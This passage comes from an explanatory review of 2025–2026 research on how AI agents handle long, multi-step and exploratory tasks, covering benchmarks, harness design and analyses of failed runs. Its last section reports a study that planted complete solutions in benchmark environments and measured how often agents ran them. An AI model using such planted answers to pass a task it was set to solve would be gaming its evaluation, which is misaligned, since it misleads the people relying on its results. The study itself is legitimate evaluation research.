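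Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their totals helped one model family at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then fell even faster. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this task suits that remedy unusually well because the running total contains everything the model needs from the past. In a real project, a harness that shortened the history this way could delete something important.

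Sinha and colleagues also gave models lists of words in one turn and measured the longest list whose numbers they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions, if its errors were independent. A sum is not a strict chain, because the numbers can be added in any order, but multiplying a series of small matrices gave similar results. Even these 2025 scores make it hard to argue that reasoning models fail long tasks because they cannot carry out many simple steps.

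It is less clear whether self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar occurred in about 48% of failures on household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general questions that need tools. These estimates are rough, and an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own history or may not know what else to try.

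### Escape rooms with up to 25 parts

In the running-total task, the model is told at the start what each step is. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the agent has to work out the steps itself. Each puzzle is an escape room of unfamiliar tools and items, and the output of one tool is often an input to another.

A program builds each room backwards from the final tool. For each input a tool needs, the program either connects a tool already in the room that produces the right kind of output or adds a new one, which then needs inputs of its own. It continues until the room has the chosen number of parts, or nodes, and never lets the connections form a loop. The program then runs the tools forwards to compute the one correct answer, and a language model writes story clues that hint at which output goes where.

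Some of the room's tools and items are hidden in containers and appear only after the agent has solved the node that releases them. On each turn the agent can inspect things or use tools. If it gives a tool the wrong inputs, it learns which ones were wrong and can try again. In one ten-node room, Claude Opus 4.6 cleaned up a piece of text to get a password, used it to unzip a file, found the shortest route on the map inside, and fed the route's length into a series of calculations. It finished in 12 turns without an error.

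The table shows the share of rooms that people and the three strongest models solved. There were 60 rooms of each size up to 20 nodes, and 30 rooms with 25 nodes.

| Solver | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes | 20 nodes | 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
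| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

People solved more rooms than any model at every size. The best model trailed them by less than two percentage points at 5 and 15 nodes, about 12 points at 10 nodes, 11 points at 20 nodes and 20 points at 25 nodes. The last column is imprecise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4 solved rooms out of the 30 largest are compatible with a true success rate of about 5 to 30%, but the drop from 60% is too large to be chance. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would presumably score higher.

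Guo and colleagues also recorded partial progress, which shows that the unresolved nodes were concentrated in a minority of runs. In the 20-node rooms, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 82% of the nodes and succeeded in 60% of its runs. If it had resolved each node independently with probability 82%, it would have resolved all 20 in only about 2% of runs, since 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02. If it resolved every node in its successful runs, it must have resolved about 55% in the failed ones, leaving an average of about nine of the 20 unresolved. The number left unresolved in failed runs was probably a little lower, because agents and people sometimes reached the answer without resolving every node.

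Dependence between the steps can produce this clustering by itself. Suppose the 20 nodes formed a single chain, and a run that failed to resolve one node could not reach any of the later ones. If the chance of getting past each node were 97.5%, 60% of runs would succeed and the average run would resolve 77% of the nodes, close to the observed 82%. But each model tried each room only once, so we can't tell from the results whether the same rooms would stop it every time, as METR found for many of its tasks.

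Guo and colleagues think the main difficulty is carrying results from one tool to the next. In five-node rooms, most models used a tool before they had all its inputs in less than 9% of the relevant calls. At 20 nodes, the figure was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for the weakest model on this measure, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The share of calls whose inputs came from the right earlier outputs was between 77 and 90% for most models in five-node rooms, but only about half for the best two at 20 nodes. These figures fit the explanation but probably overstate it, because an agent that is stuck for any reason will keep guessing, and each guess counts as another call with the wrong inputs.

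GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, but it solved only 57% of the five-node rooms, which need about nine tool calls, and 20% of the 20-node rooms. It omitted required tool inputs about three times per room at five nodes and eleven times at 20. Carrying out a long list of known steps is a different ability from working out how unfamiliar tools fit together. Extra reasoning did not reliably help with the latter. DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary model at five and ten nodes, equally well at 15 and slightly better at 20.

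### What a harder setting changes

Adding nodes to an escape room can lengthen the chain of dependent steps, but it also adds tools to choose from, clues to read and things to discover. The number of nodes doesn't determine the dependency depth, because two rooms with 20 nodes can have longest chains of quite different lengths, depending on how the nodes connect.

*Agentick* (Berseth and colleagues, 2026) varies even more factors at once. The benchmark has 37 small games on a grid, such as finding keys for coloured doors, at four levels from easy to expert. Depending on the game, a higher level can mean a larger grid, more objects, more constraints and more moves. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 49% on the easy level to 19% on the expert level.

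Berseth and colleagues also tested small neural networks without a language model, which learned each game from its images by reinforcement learning, with a separate network for every game and level. Their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The decline on harder tasks is therefore not limited to language models, and how language models produce text cannot fully explain it. The two kinds of agent may still fail for different reasons. Each network got two million steps of practice whether its game was easy or hard, while GPT-5 mini had no practice and saw only the current position, with no record of its earlier moves.

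*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of a task separately from how misleading its options are. The agent fills gaps in a timetable of 35 slots, for example by choosing courses. Each gap has its own rules, such as a maximum price, and the whole timetable has limits on things like total cost. More gaps mean the agent must make more choices. To make the options misleading, the researchers add decoys, options that satisfy the rules for their own gap but make it impossible to keep the whole timetable within its limits.

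With no decoys, adding gaps led to more tool calls, as intended. With the number of gaps fixed at 15, adding decoys lowered the scores of all three models in that test. So a task can become much harder without requiring more choices. The decoys resemble the gift boxes in the shop with limited storage, where the best choice depends on the whole plan. In the full set of tests, on 13 models, the stronger models' scores fell as either gaps or decoys increased. Each combination of gap and decoy counts had only six timetables, one for each subject area, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The gaps also don't form a strict chain, because the agent can fill them in any order and revise earlier choices.

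A setting that seems to change only the depth of a task also reduces the number of valid orders for its steps. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) audits this in a task that always has eight operations. If none depends on another, the agent can do them in any of 40,320 orders. Four chains of two leave 2,520 valid orders, two chains of four leave 70, and a single chain of eight leaves one.

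The main results come from short programs, not language models, so Anand and colleagues knew each program's weakness in advance. A program that chose the order at random always succeeded when there were no dependencies and almost never with a single chain. A program that checked the order and remembered all the values succeeded every time, at every depth. The random program's chances depended on more than depth. It had a 1 in 16 chance with four separate chains of two, but only a 1 in 70 chance with two layers of four, which have the same depth but require the whole first layer to come before the second.

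Limited memory was a separate cause of failure. Each operation depended on one of up to eight changing values. A program that could remember only two values succeeded about 1% of the time when there were eight and they were shown only at the start. The same program never failed when the task displayed the current values after every step. Even without that display, every value could be worked out by keeping track of the announced changes.

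In another version, facts really were missing. After each successful operation, the task drew all the values afresh at random and did not show them. The agent then had to choose among b options with nothing to go on, so its chance of being right was 1/b, whatever it remembered and however long it reasoned. With N operations, of which v come when the values are visible, the chance of completing the task is at most

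(1/b)^(N − v).

With eight operations, four options and values visible only at the start, the ceiling on the success rate is 1/4⁷, or one in 16,384. The program with perfect memory had no successes in this version, but returned to 100% when it was shown the values after every step. The success rate alone would not show whether an agent had hit this ceiling or lost track on a long task, and a larger memory would fix only the second problem.

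Anand and colleagues also tried a language model, GPT-6 Luna, on a few of these tasks. It solved two out of three with no dependencies and all three with a single chain of eight. These are far too few tasks to show whether depth affects its success rate.

### How much budgets explain

A limit on steps or tokens can make an agent fail just for being slow. In *AgentEscapeBench*, wrong calls and wrong answers did not end a run, so an agent failed only by giving up or using up its allowance of actions.

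The action limit grew more slowly than some agents' use of tools. It rose from 130 actions at 15 nodes to 160 at 20 and 200 at 25, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average number of tool calls rose from 66 at 15 nodes to 151 at 20. Calls and actions aren't equivalent, because an agent could apparently make several calls in one action. GPT-5.4 averaged 214 calls in the 20-node rooms, where the limit was 160 actions. Still, if Gemini's average had risen by as much again, many of its 25-node runs would have reached the limit.

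Gemini's partial progress also suggests that the allowance cut runs short. The model solved 13% of the 25-node rooms but resolved 74% of their nodes. By the same calculation as before, its failed runs resolved about 70% of the nodes, compared with 55% in the 20-node rooms. If the nodes formed a single chain and each run stopped at the first node it could not resolve, a 13% success rate would mean that only about 41% of nodes were resolved. The difference could arise because runs were still making progress when the allowance ran out, or because the last few nodes shared an obstacle. The steepest drop in the table is therefore probably the least informative about what the model could eventually have done.

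Call limits explain less of the other declines. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101 calls in the 20-node rooms, compared with Gemini's 151, and still failed 29% of them. A perfect solver needs only about 37 calls for a 20-node room, so when an agent reached the 160-call limit, most of its calls had usually been wrong or unnecessary.

Anand and colleagues' study shows how much the number of errors allowed can matter on its own. One program guessed each answer at random but never repeated a wrong guess. It completed 6.5% of the tasks with eight errors allowed. Raising the limit to 56 gave it no more knowledge of the answers, but it then completed every task, using an average of 28 calls where a perfect program needed eight.

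In *AgentCE-Bench*, the effect of the 600-step limit depends on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 454 steps and scored 57%, so the limit may well have cut off some of its runs. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 156 steps and scored 75%, so the limit probably explains few of its failures. A run also failed if the model exceeded 16,384 tokens in a single response more than three times.

Giving the same agents more steps on the tasks they failed would show whether they ran out of steps or kept making mistakes. If Gemini 3.1 Pro finished most of the 25-node rooms when allowed 400 actions, its 13% success rate would reflect how slowly it works. If it kept making the same mistakes, as the models did in the Tower of Hanoi, the extra actions would not help.

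## Controlled tests that hide information the agent must look for

Extra actions help an agent only if it uses them to learn something it needs. Some tests measure directly whether an agent does this. They hide the decisive facts, give the agent a limited number of actions to find them, and compare its choices with a strategy known to work.

### What a question is worth

Suppose one of a machine's 64 parts is faulty, all are equally likely to be the faulty one, and an agent can ask yes-or-no questions to find it. Asking "Is it among the first 32?" rules out half the parts, whatever the answer. An agent that keeps halving the remaining parts finds the fault in six questions, while one that asks about one part at a time needs about 32 on average.

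Information gain puts a number on the difference. If b(s) is the probability the agent gives to each possible state s, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

measured in bits. The expected gain from a query q is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

Gain(q) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | q, b) · H(bₒ),

where bₒ is the agent's belief after answer o. With 64 equally likely parts, the uncertainty is 6 bits. A halving question leaves 32 parts, or 5 bits, so it gains 1 bit. A question about a single part gains only about 0.12 bits, because the answer is almost always no. A yes-or-no answer can't gain more than 1 bit on average, so no strategy beats six questions here.

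Information gain doesn't measure how much the information is worth. In the tea shop, cocoa and coffee each had two equally likely levels of demand, so a query about either one gained 1 bit, but the cocoa query was worth 20 dollars and the coffee query only 2. When the whole task is to find a hidden fact, though, information gain is a good guide to which query to make next.

### Traps that reward early stopping

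*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks in which the first good result an agent finds is probably a trap. The agent has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds as a share of the best possible value. A bad query uses up one of these queries but doesn't lower the score, so the agent has no reason to avoid risky queries.

In the function task, the agent picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has eight hills. Seven are at most 5 high, and the eighth is very narrow and 20 high. An agent that keeps picking numbers near the top of a low hill will never find the high one.

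In the tree task, the agent can query the reward of any node next to one it has already explored. Some branches offer high rewards early and then barely improve, while others start low but climb steadily to the highest rewards in the tree.

In the clause task, the agent sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which requires four particular variables to be right at the same time, so the agent meets either all 80 or none. A random setting meets them one time in 16. The other 40 conditions don't involve those four variables, so working on them doesn't help the agent find the right values for the four.

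For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each task. On the function, the rule spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. On the tree, it picks the next node at random, with a higher chance for nodes whose parent had a high reward. On the clauses, it tries random settings for half of its queries and then changes one variable of the best setting at a time. The table shows average scores with 48 queries.

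| Agent | Function | Tree | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Simple rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, split into four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

None of the ten model settings beat the simple rule on any task. Larger budgets also helped the models much less than they helped the rules. One failed run on the function task clearly shows premature commitment. The small model Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and then spent the other 42 near low hills.

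The comparison with the rules is a little unfair, because the same people built the traps and chose the rules' settings. Scattering 80% of the queries, for example, would be wasteful on a curve with one broad hill. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results, although more reasoning made GPT-5 mini do worse.

The last row of the table avoids the first problem, since it compares GPT-5 with itself. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries among four separate runs that couldn't see one another's results, and kept the best value. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this, because a single run could make the same queries with more information. Yet GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94. Splitting the queries can help an agent that rarely changes course. Suppose such an agent has a 30% chance of finding the best branch in 12 queries, but only a 40%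 chance in 48. The probability that at least one of four short runs finds it is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. GPT-5's scores barely changed on the other two tasks, but most of the smaller models gained on all three.

On tasks near METR's time horizons, retrying helped less than it would if failures were random, because agents tended to fail the same tasks every time. On the tree, different runs seem to commit to different branches, so retrying helps.

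Summarising the history can also break the habit. The researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B's history several times per run with a summary of its queries, its best result and the areas it had not explored. Its best score on the function task rose from 0.33 to 0.62, still well short of the rule's 0.97. Although the summary contained only facts the model had already seen, listing the unexplored areas came close to an instruction on where to look, so the gain doesn't show that a shorter history alone would help.

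### Do exploration errors cause failure?

The score in these tasks shows that an agent missed the best answer, but not which of its actions were mistakes. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to classify each action. Their agent moves one cell at a time on a grid map and sees only where it is and which directions are open. Some cells contain subtasks with meaningless names such as D7UX. The agent may have to complete other subtasks first, and it learns which ones only when it reaches the cell.

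What the agent ought to do depends on what it has found:

- If no known subtask is ready to complete, it must explore.
- If the final goal is ready, it must go there, which is exploitation.
- If other subtasks are ready and no reachable cell remains unvisited, it must also exploit.
- If subtasks are ready and unvisited cells remain, it may do either.

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful cell nor gets closer to one. With several useful cells in different directions, an agent could wander back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also count a move as an error if it closes a loop through cells the agent has already visited, or reuses a cell or path more than twice, without any progress in between. An error counts against exploration, exploitation or both, depending on what the agent should have been doing. The method doesn't assume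 a single best route, so agents with different sensible strategies can all score well.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for nearly all the variation in success between them (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). The task's design largely explains this contrast. An agent that never finds the subtasks can't finish, but it also has few chances to make exploitation errors, so its exploitation error rate can be low.

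The strong correlation does not by itself show that bad exploration causes failure. Part of it comes from how the researchers count errors. An agent that gets stuck with no subtask ready keeps making exploration errors until its budget runs out, so whatever made it stuck also raises its error rate. If it has lost track of which cells it has visited, for example, the underlying problem is memory. More capable models may also be better at many things, including both exploring and completing tasks.

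Experiments that change the agent's behaviour are better evidence. Adding an instruction to GPT-4.1's prompt to prioritise unvisited cells reduced its exploration errors and produced the highest success rate of the four prompts tested. This supports the claim that exploration affects success, at least in that model.

A larger change came from giving the model a record of its progress. Park and colleagues had a simple program list visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and subtasks ready to complete, and showed the list to the model on every turn. The list contained only information that followed from what the agent had already seen. GPT-4.1's success rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Exploration errors fell by more than 80% in both models, and exploitation errors fell by 47% in Gemini and 73% in GPT-4.1. Much of the apparent difficulty with exploration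 was therefore due to poor record-keeping.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the meaningless names with steps in cooking pasta. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration error rate rose by a third, but its success rate stayed at 25%. This is weak evidence, with only 20 runs of each version, but it is a reason not to treat the error rate as a direct measure of success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% success in the main experiment, so the best models of early 2026 could solve the maps.

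### More turns and more lookalikes

If poor exploration holds an agent back, a bigger budget should help only when the agent makes informative queries. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025 on 96 "black boxes", each with a hidden rule. A model could try inputs and see the outputs, and then had to predict the outputs for new inputs or otherwise use what it had learned.

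When Yin and colleagues doubled the exploration turns from 10 to 20 and the attempts at each answer from one to two, agents improved by an average of more than 10% on computer code, logic circuits and interactive puzzles. Some of that improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the extra exploration. The two changes together barely helped on physical systems, encryption and opponents' strategies in games. The researchers mainly blame poor calculation for the physics results, so encryption and games are better evidence of poor exploration.

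In one encryption example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wasted most of its first four queries. The hidden rule was a zigzag cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message without changing them. Gemini began with the single letters a, b, c and z. A single letter can't be rearranged, so the queries after the first revealed almost nothing. A long string of different letters would have revealed much more, because it would have shown where each letter moved. Gemini then tried short words and got none of the test questions right.

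Yin and colleagues also tested whether models adapt their queries to the answers. In one version, three models got feedback after every query, and in the other they got all the answers at the end. Their accuracy was about the same in both. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models couldn't improve their strategy as they went, but the models' wasteful queries are more convincing evidence, because immediate feedback doesn't always help even an ideal agent. For example, to find one faulty part among 64, an agent can number the parts in binary and ask about each of the six digits of the faulty part's number. It can write all six questions before hearing any answers.

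A search also becomes harder when wrong answers look right. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites for tasks such as shopping, booking and finding messages. They added distractors that looked like the right item in a list and differed only in a detail on the item's own page, such as the seller or the delivery policy. The forecast in Shen and colleagues' hardware store was a similar distractor, because an agent could act on it without checking.

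The researchers counted exploration as successful if the last item the agent opened before its final choice was the right one. The table shows how often that happened.

| Agent | One distractor | Three distractors | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 89.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 51.4% | 34% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 32.8% | 49% |
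| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 37.3% | 31% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 32.3% | 26% |

An agent that opened one candidate at random and accepted it would succeed half the time with one distractor and a quarter of the time with three. Fara, a small model, did only somewhat better. Claude and GPT-5.4 clearly checked most of the candidates, but Claude's failure rate still rose from about 1 in 77 tasks to 1 in 10, which would matter to anyone relying on it to order the right product.

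The tasks must have differed in more than the number of distractors, because Claude succeeded on only 90.6% of tasks with no distractors, which named the item outright, and did better with one distractor. But hiding the decisive fact one click further away did produce a similar split between the agents. Claude succeeded 98.2% of the time and Fara 72.8% when they could identify the item by searching and filtering a list, compared with 88.3% and 38.9% when they had to open the item's page.

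Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs that reached the same point on a website and then diverged. When the failed agent had made its final choice too early, it had most often skipped opening another item or moving to another page. The small models sometimes hadn't searched at all.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best evidence that language models' weakness in exploration is not lasting comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to try things, guess the rules and test its guesses.

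The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level using no more actions than that human baseline. A low score can come from unfinished levels, wasted actions or both.

The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

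Those scores came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which passes on only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Decoder reported that the harness discards the model's reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from a harness that kept that reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness. ARC Prize defended its standard harness on the grounds that it gives every developer's model the same conditions.

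In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both set-ups. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's reasoning between actions and condenses the history using the developer's own method. In the table, "Effort" is how much reasoning the model was set to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
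| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the adapted harness with reasoning turned off than on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. The adapted harness contained no information about the games, but it let the model build on what it had already worked out. On games that both set-ups solved, runs on the adapted harness used about half as many tokens. Park and colleagues similarly found that a better record of known facts greatly reduced apparent exploration errors.

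The newer model accounts for part of the rise. On the standard harness, the best OpenAI score went from 7.78% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort added another 36 points.

At maximum effort on the adapted harness, the model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understand a game's rules, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games, because an AI might need far more trial and error.

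By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score required the adapted harness. ARC Prize reports results from the two harnesses separately because they test different things. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, which shows how much a strong model's score can drop when it has to rely on its own notes.

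A harness can also supply a method of exploration. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen, and plan their moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model. The second score is partly the result of a retry: when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while building the harness. Even so, a retry is unlikely to explain most of an 82-point gain, so the model could find out more than its low score on the standard harness suggested.

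The method does not need a leading company's model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the downloadable model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. It has no separately trained exploration strategy and was not trained on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, not record-keeping alone.

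ARC-AGI-3's games are small and self-contained, have definite goals, and respond to the same action in the same way every time. Real investigations often have none of these features. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games but succeeded on only about 36% of the simulated laboratory tasks, where it also had to handle the apparatus. Weaker models still score far lower on the games, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in ARC Prize's table in October.

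### Going back to a promising place

An agent can also explore better by returning to earlier discoveries instead of always continuing from its current position. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) tests this in text adventure games, where the player types commands and may need to take many useful actions before scoring any points. Its agent, GLoW, builds on Go-Explore, an older algorithm that stores the situations it has reached, picks a promising one, goes back to it and explores from there.

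GLoW keeps its five best runs and asks a language model where they got stuck and which places might lead further. It returns to one of those places by replaying the commands that led there. It then makes three attempts from there, comparing them to learn which actions helped. In the game Zork1, for example, a run may reach a cellar and fail because a troll blocks the way. Taking a sword earlier earns no points, so an agent that follows the score has no reason to do it. By comparing several attempts, GLoW can learn that the sword gets it past the troll.

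With GPT-4.1 mini and 1,000 actions per game, GLoW scored 73.0 on Zork1. The next best language-model agent, which had its earlier runs in its prompt, scored 51.7. On Ludicorp, the scores were 73.7 and 32.0. GLoW scored highest among the language-model agents on seven of ten games, but each game had only three trials, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A reinforcement-learning system scored 103.4 on Zork1, but it used about 800,000 actions.

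How much an agent gains from returning to stored places depends on the game and on how well it chooses where to go and what to try next. An earlier language-model agent that, like GLoW, stored and revisited places scored 44.3 on Zork1, slightly below an ordinary agent's 48.3. On Deephome, however, it scored 71.3 against the ordinary agent's 11.0, and GLoW scored only slightly higher, at 75.0. When Kim and Hwang removed GLoW's record of its best runs and its comparison of attempts, its score on Ludicorp fell from 73.7 to 22.0.

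GLoW can return to an earlier state by restarting the game and replaying its commands. A coding agent can do much the same by restoring an earlier copy of the files. An agent that has sent an order to a supplier can't go back, so it has to gather the information it needs before it acts.

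## What the records of failed runs show

The record of a run contains every action the agent took and every result it received, and often the reasoning it wrote. The simplest way to analyse failed runs is for a person or a language model to read each record and label what went wrong. This works for any task, but mistakes are easier to see than their causes, and the reader may label the final error when an earlier one had already made success impossible. Researchers can also plant a useful clue and check whether the agent uses it, though this doesn't show why it did or didn't. A more demanding method is to have the agent write down what it believes before each action and compare this with the evidence it has seen. This can show when an agent is guessing, but only in tasks where someone can work out the correct belief. The agent's actions may also not depend on the beliefs it writes down.

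### Labels for 47 failed runs

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, built four kinds of task with hidden rules that the agent has to work out by acting:

- In Turn On Lights, the agent has 200 steps to switch on every light in a network. Switching one light can also change others, and the agent sees which lights are on after each step.
- In AI Trading, it buys and sells shares whose prices depend on hidden factors, with hints in the daily news.
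- In Energy Dispatch, it has to meet a region's electricity demand day after day within a budget, while the output of wind and solar plants rises and falls in hidden cycles. Repeated shortfalls end the run.
- In Repo System, it installs software packages until a project runs. Installing one package can remove or change another.

The table shows average results over four attempts at each of 30 tasks per kind.

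| Task | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights (success) | 81.7% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| AI Trading (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 17.3% |
| Energy Dispatch (success) | 25.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Repo System (success) | 77.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% |

Xu and colleagues then read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model they tested. In 38, they saw poor exploration, meaning the agent settled on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, the agent had gathered the relevant information but later failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight. In 13, it kept repeating an invalid action after the environment had rejected it. Only two runs showed an inability to plan.

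That makes 80 labels for 47 runs, so some runs have more than one. At least 18 runs must have shown both poor exploration and a memory failure, because those two labels were given 65 times (38 plus 27) across the 47 runs. The labels don't show which problem came first in those runs. An agent that forgets which switches it has tried will also explore badly, and a simple list of visited and unvisited places removed most exploration errors on Park and colleagues' grid maps.

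Some of the memory failures may also have come from the harness. To save space, it kept the agent's past actions and their results in the prompt but dropped its earlier reasoning. If the agent had worked out that one light controls another, it had to do so again on the next step. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning, so this design choice could matter a great deal.

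The finding that planning was rarely the problem has better support. When Xu and colleagues put the hidden rules of Turn On Lights in the prompt, the leading models solved nearly every task, so they could plan once they knew the rules. Without the rules, extra steps helped little, as most models' success levelled off well before the step limit. Weaker models often did worse than an agent that acted at random. But finding a rule takes both informative experiments and correct conclusions, so an agent that ran good experiments and misread the results could look much like one that explored badly.

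### Solutions that agents found and did not use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three existing benchmarks to test whether agents use a valuable discovery. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified contains reported problems in real software, and AppWorld contains everyday chores in simulated apps, such as those for email and payments. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's starting folder. On AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, which described it as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

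An agent counted as finding the solution if one of its commands displayed the file's name or the help entry. It counted as using the solution if it then ran any command that referred to the solution, even just to read the file. Each agent tried every task ten times.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | found 81%, used 37% | found 79%, used 50% | found 80%, used 50% |
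| SWE-Bench Verified | found 98%, used 17% | found 53%, used 6% | found 94%, used 15% |
| AppWorld | found 98%, used 0.5% | found 100%, used 0.3% | found 91%, used 6% |

These are shares of all runs, including those that never found the solution. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in about 63% of the runs that found it, so "ignore" is too strong a word for that benchmark. It is much more accurate for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, where no model used more than 18% of the solutions it found. The planted solutions therefore barely helped on those two benchmarks. The success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld, compared with 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench.

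Telling the agent to explore made only a modest difference. With a basic prompt on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs. An instruction to explore the environment first raised this to 29%, and adding advice to be curious or to reflect after each step raised it to 30 or 31%. The strongest version, an instruction to investigate every file it found before going on, raised it to 37%. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table already include that instruction, so gpt-oss-120b often left the file unopened even when instructed to look.

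Timing mattered more. Use of the file rose from 37% to 53% when Engländer and colleagues interrupted the agent as soon as it found the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant. The agent was clearly able to use the solution, since it ran the file in 95% of runs and succeeded in 82% when the task itself told it to find the file and run it.

More reasoning also increased use on Terminal-Bench, from 11% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high effort. Giving the agent a dedicated file-editing tool reduced use on SWE-Bench from 17% to 11% in one harness and from 16% to 8% in another, although the agent solved more tasks with the tool. The researchers suggest that an agent with an editing tool goes straight to editing, while one with only a command line has to look around first.

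### Was it caution?

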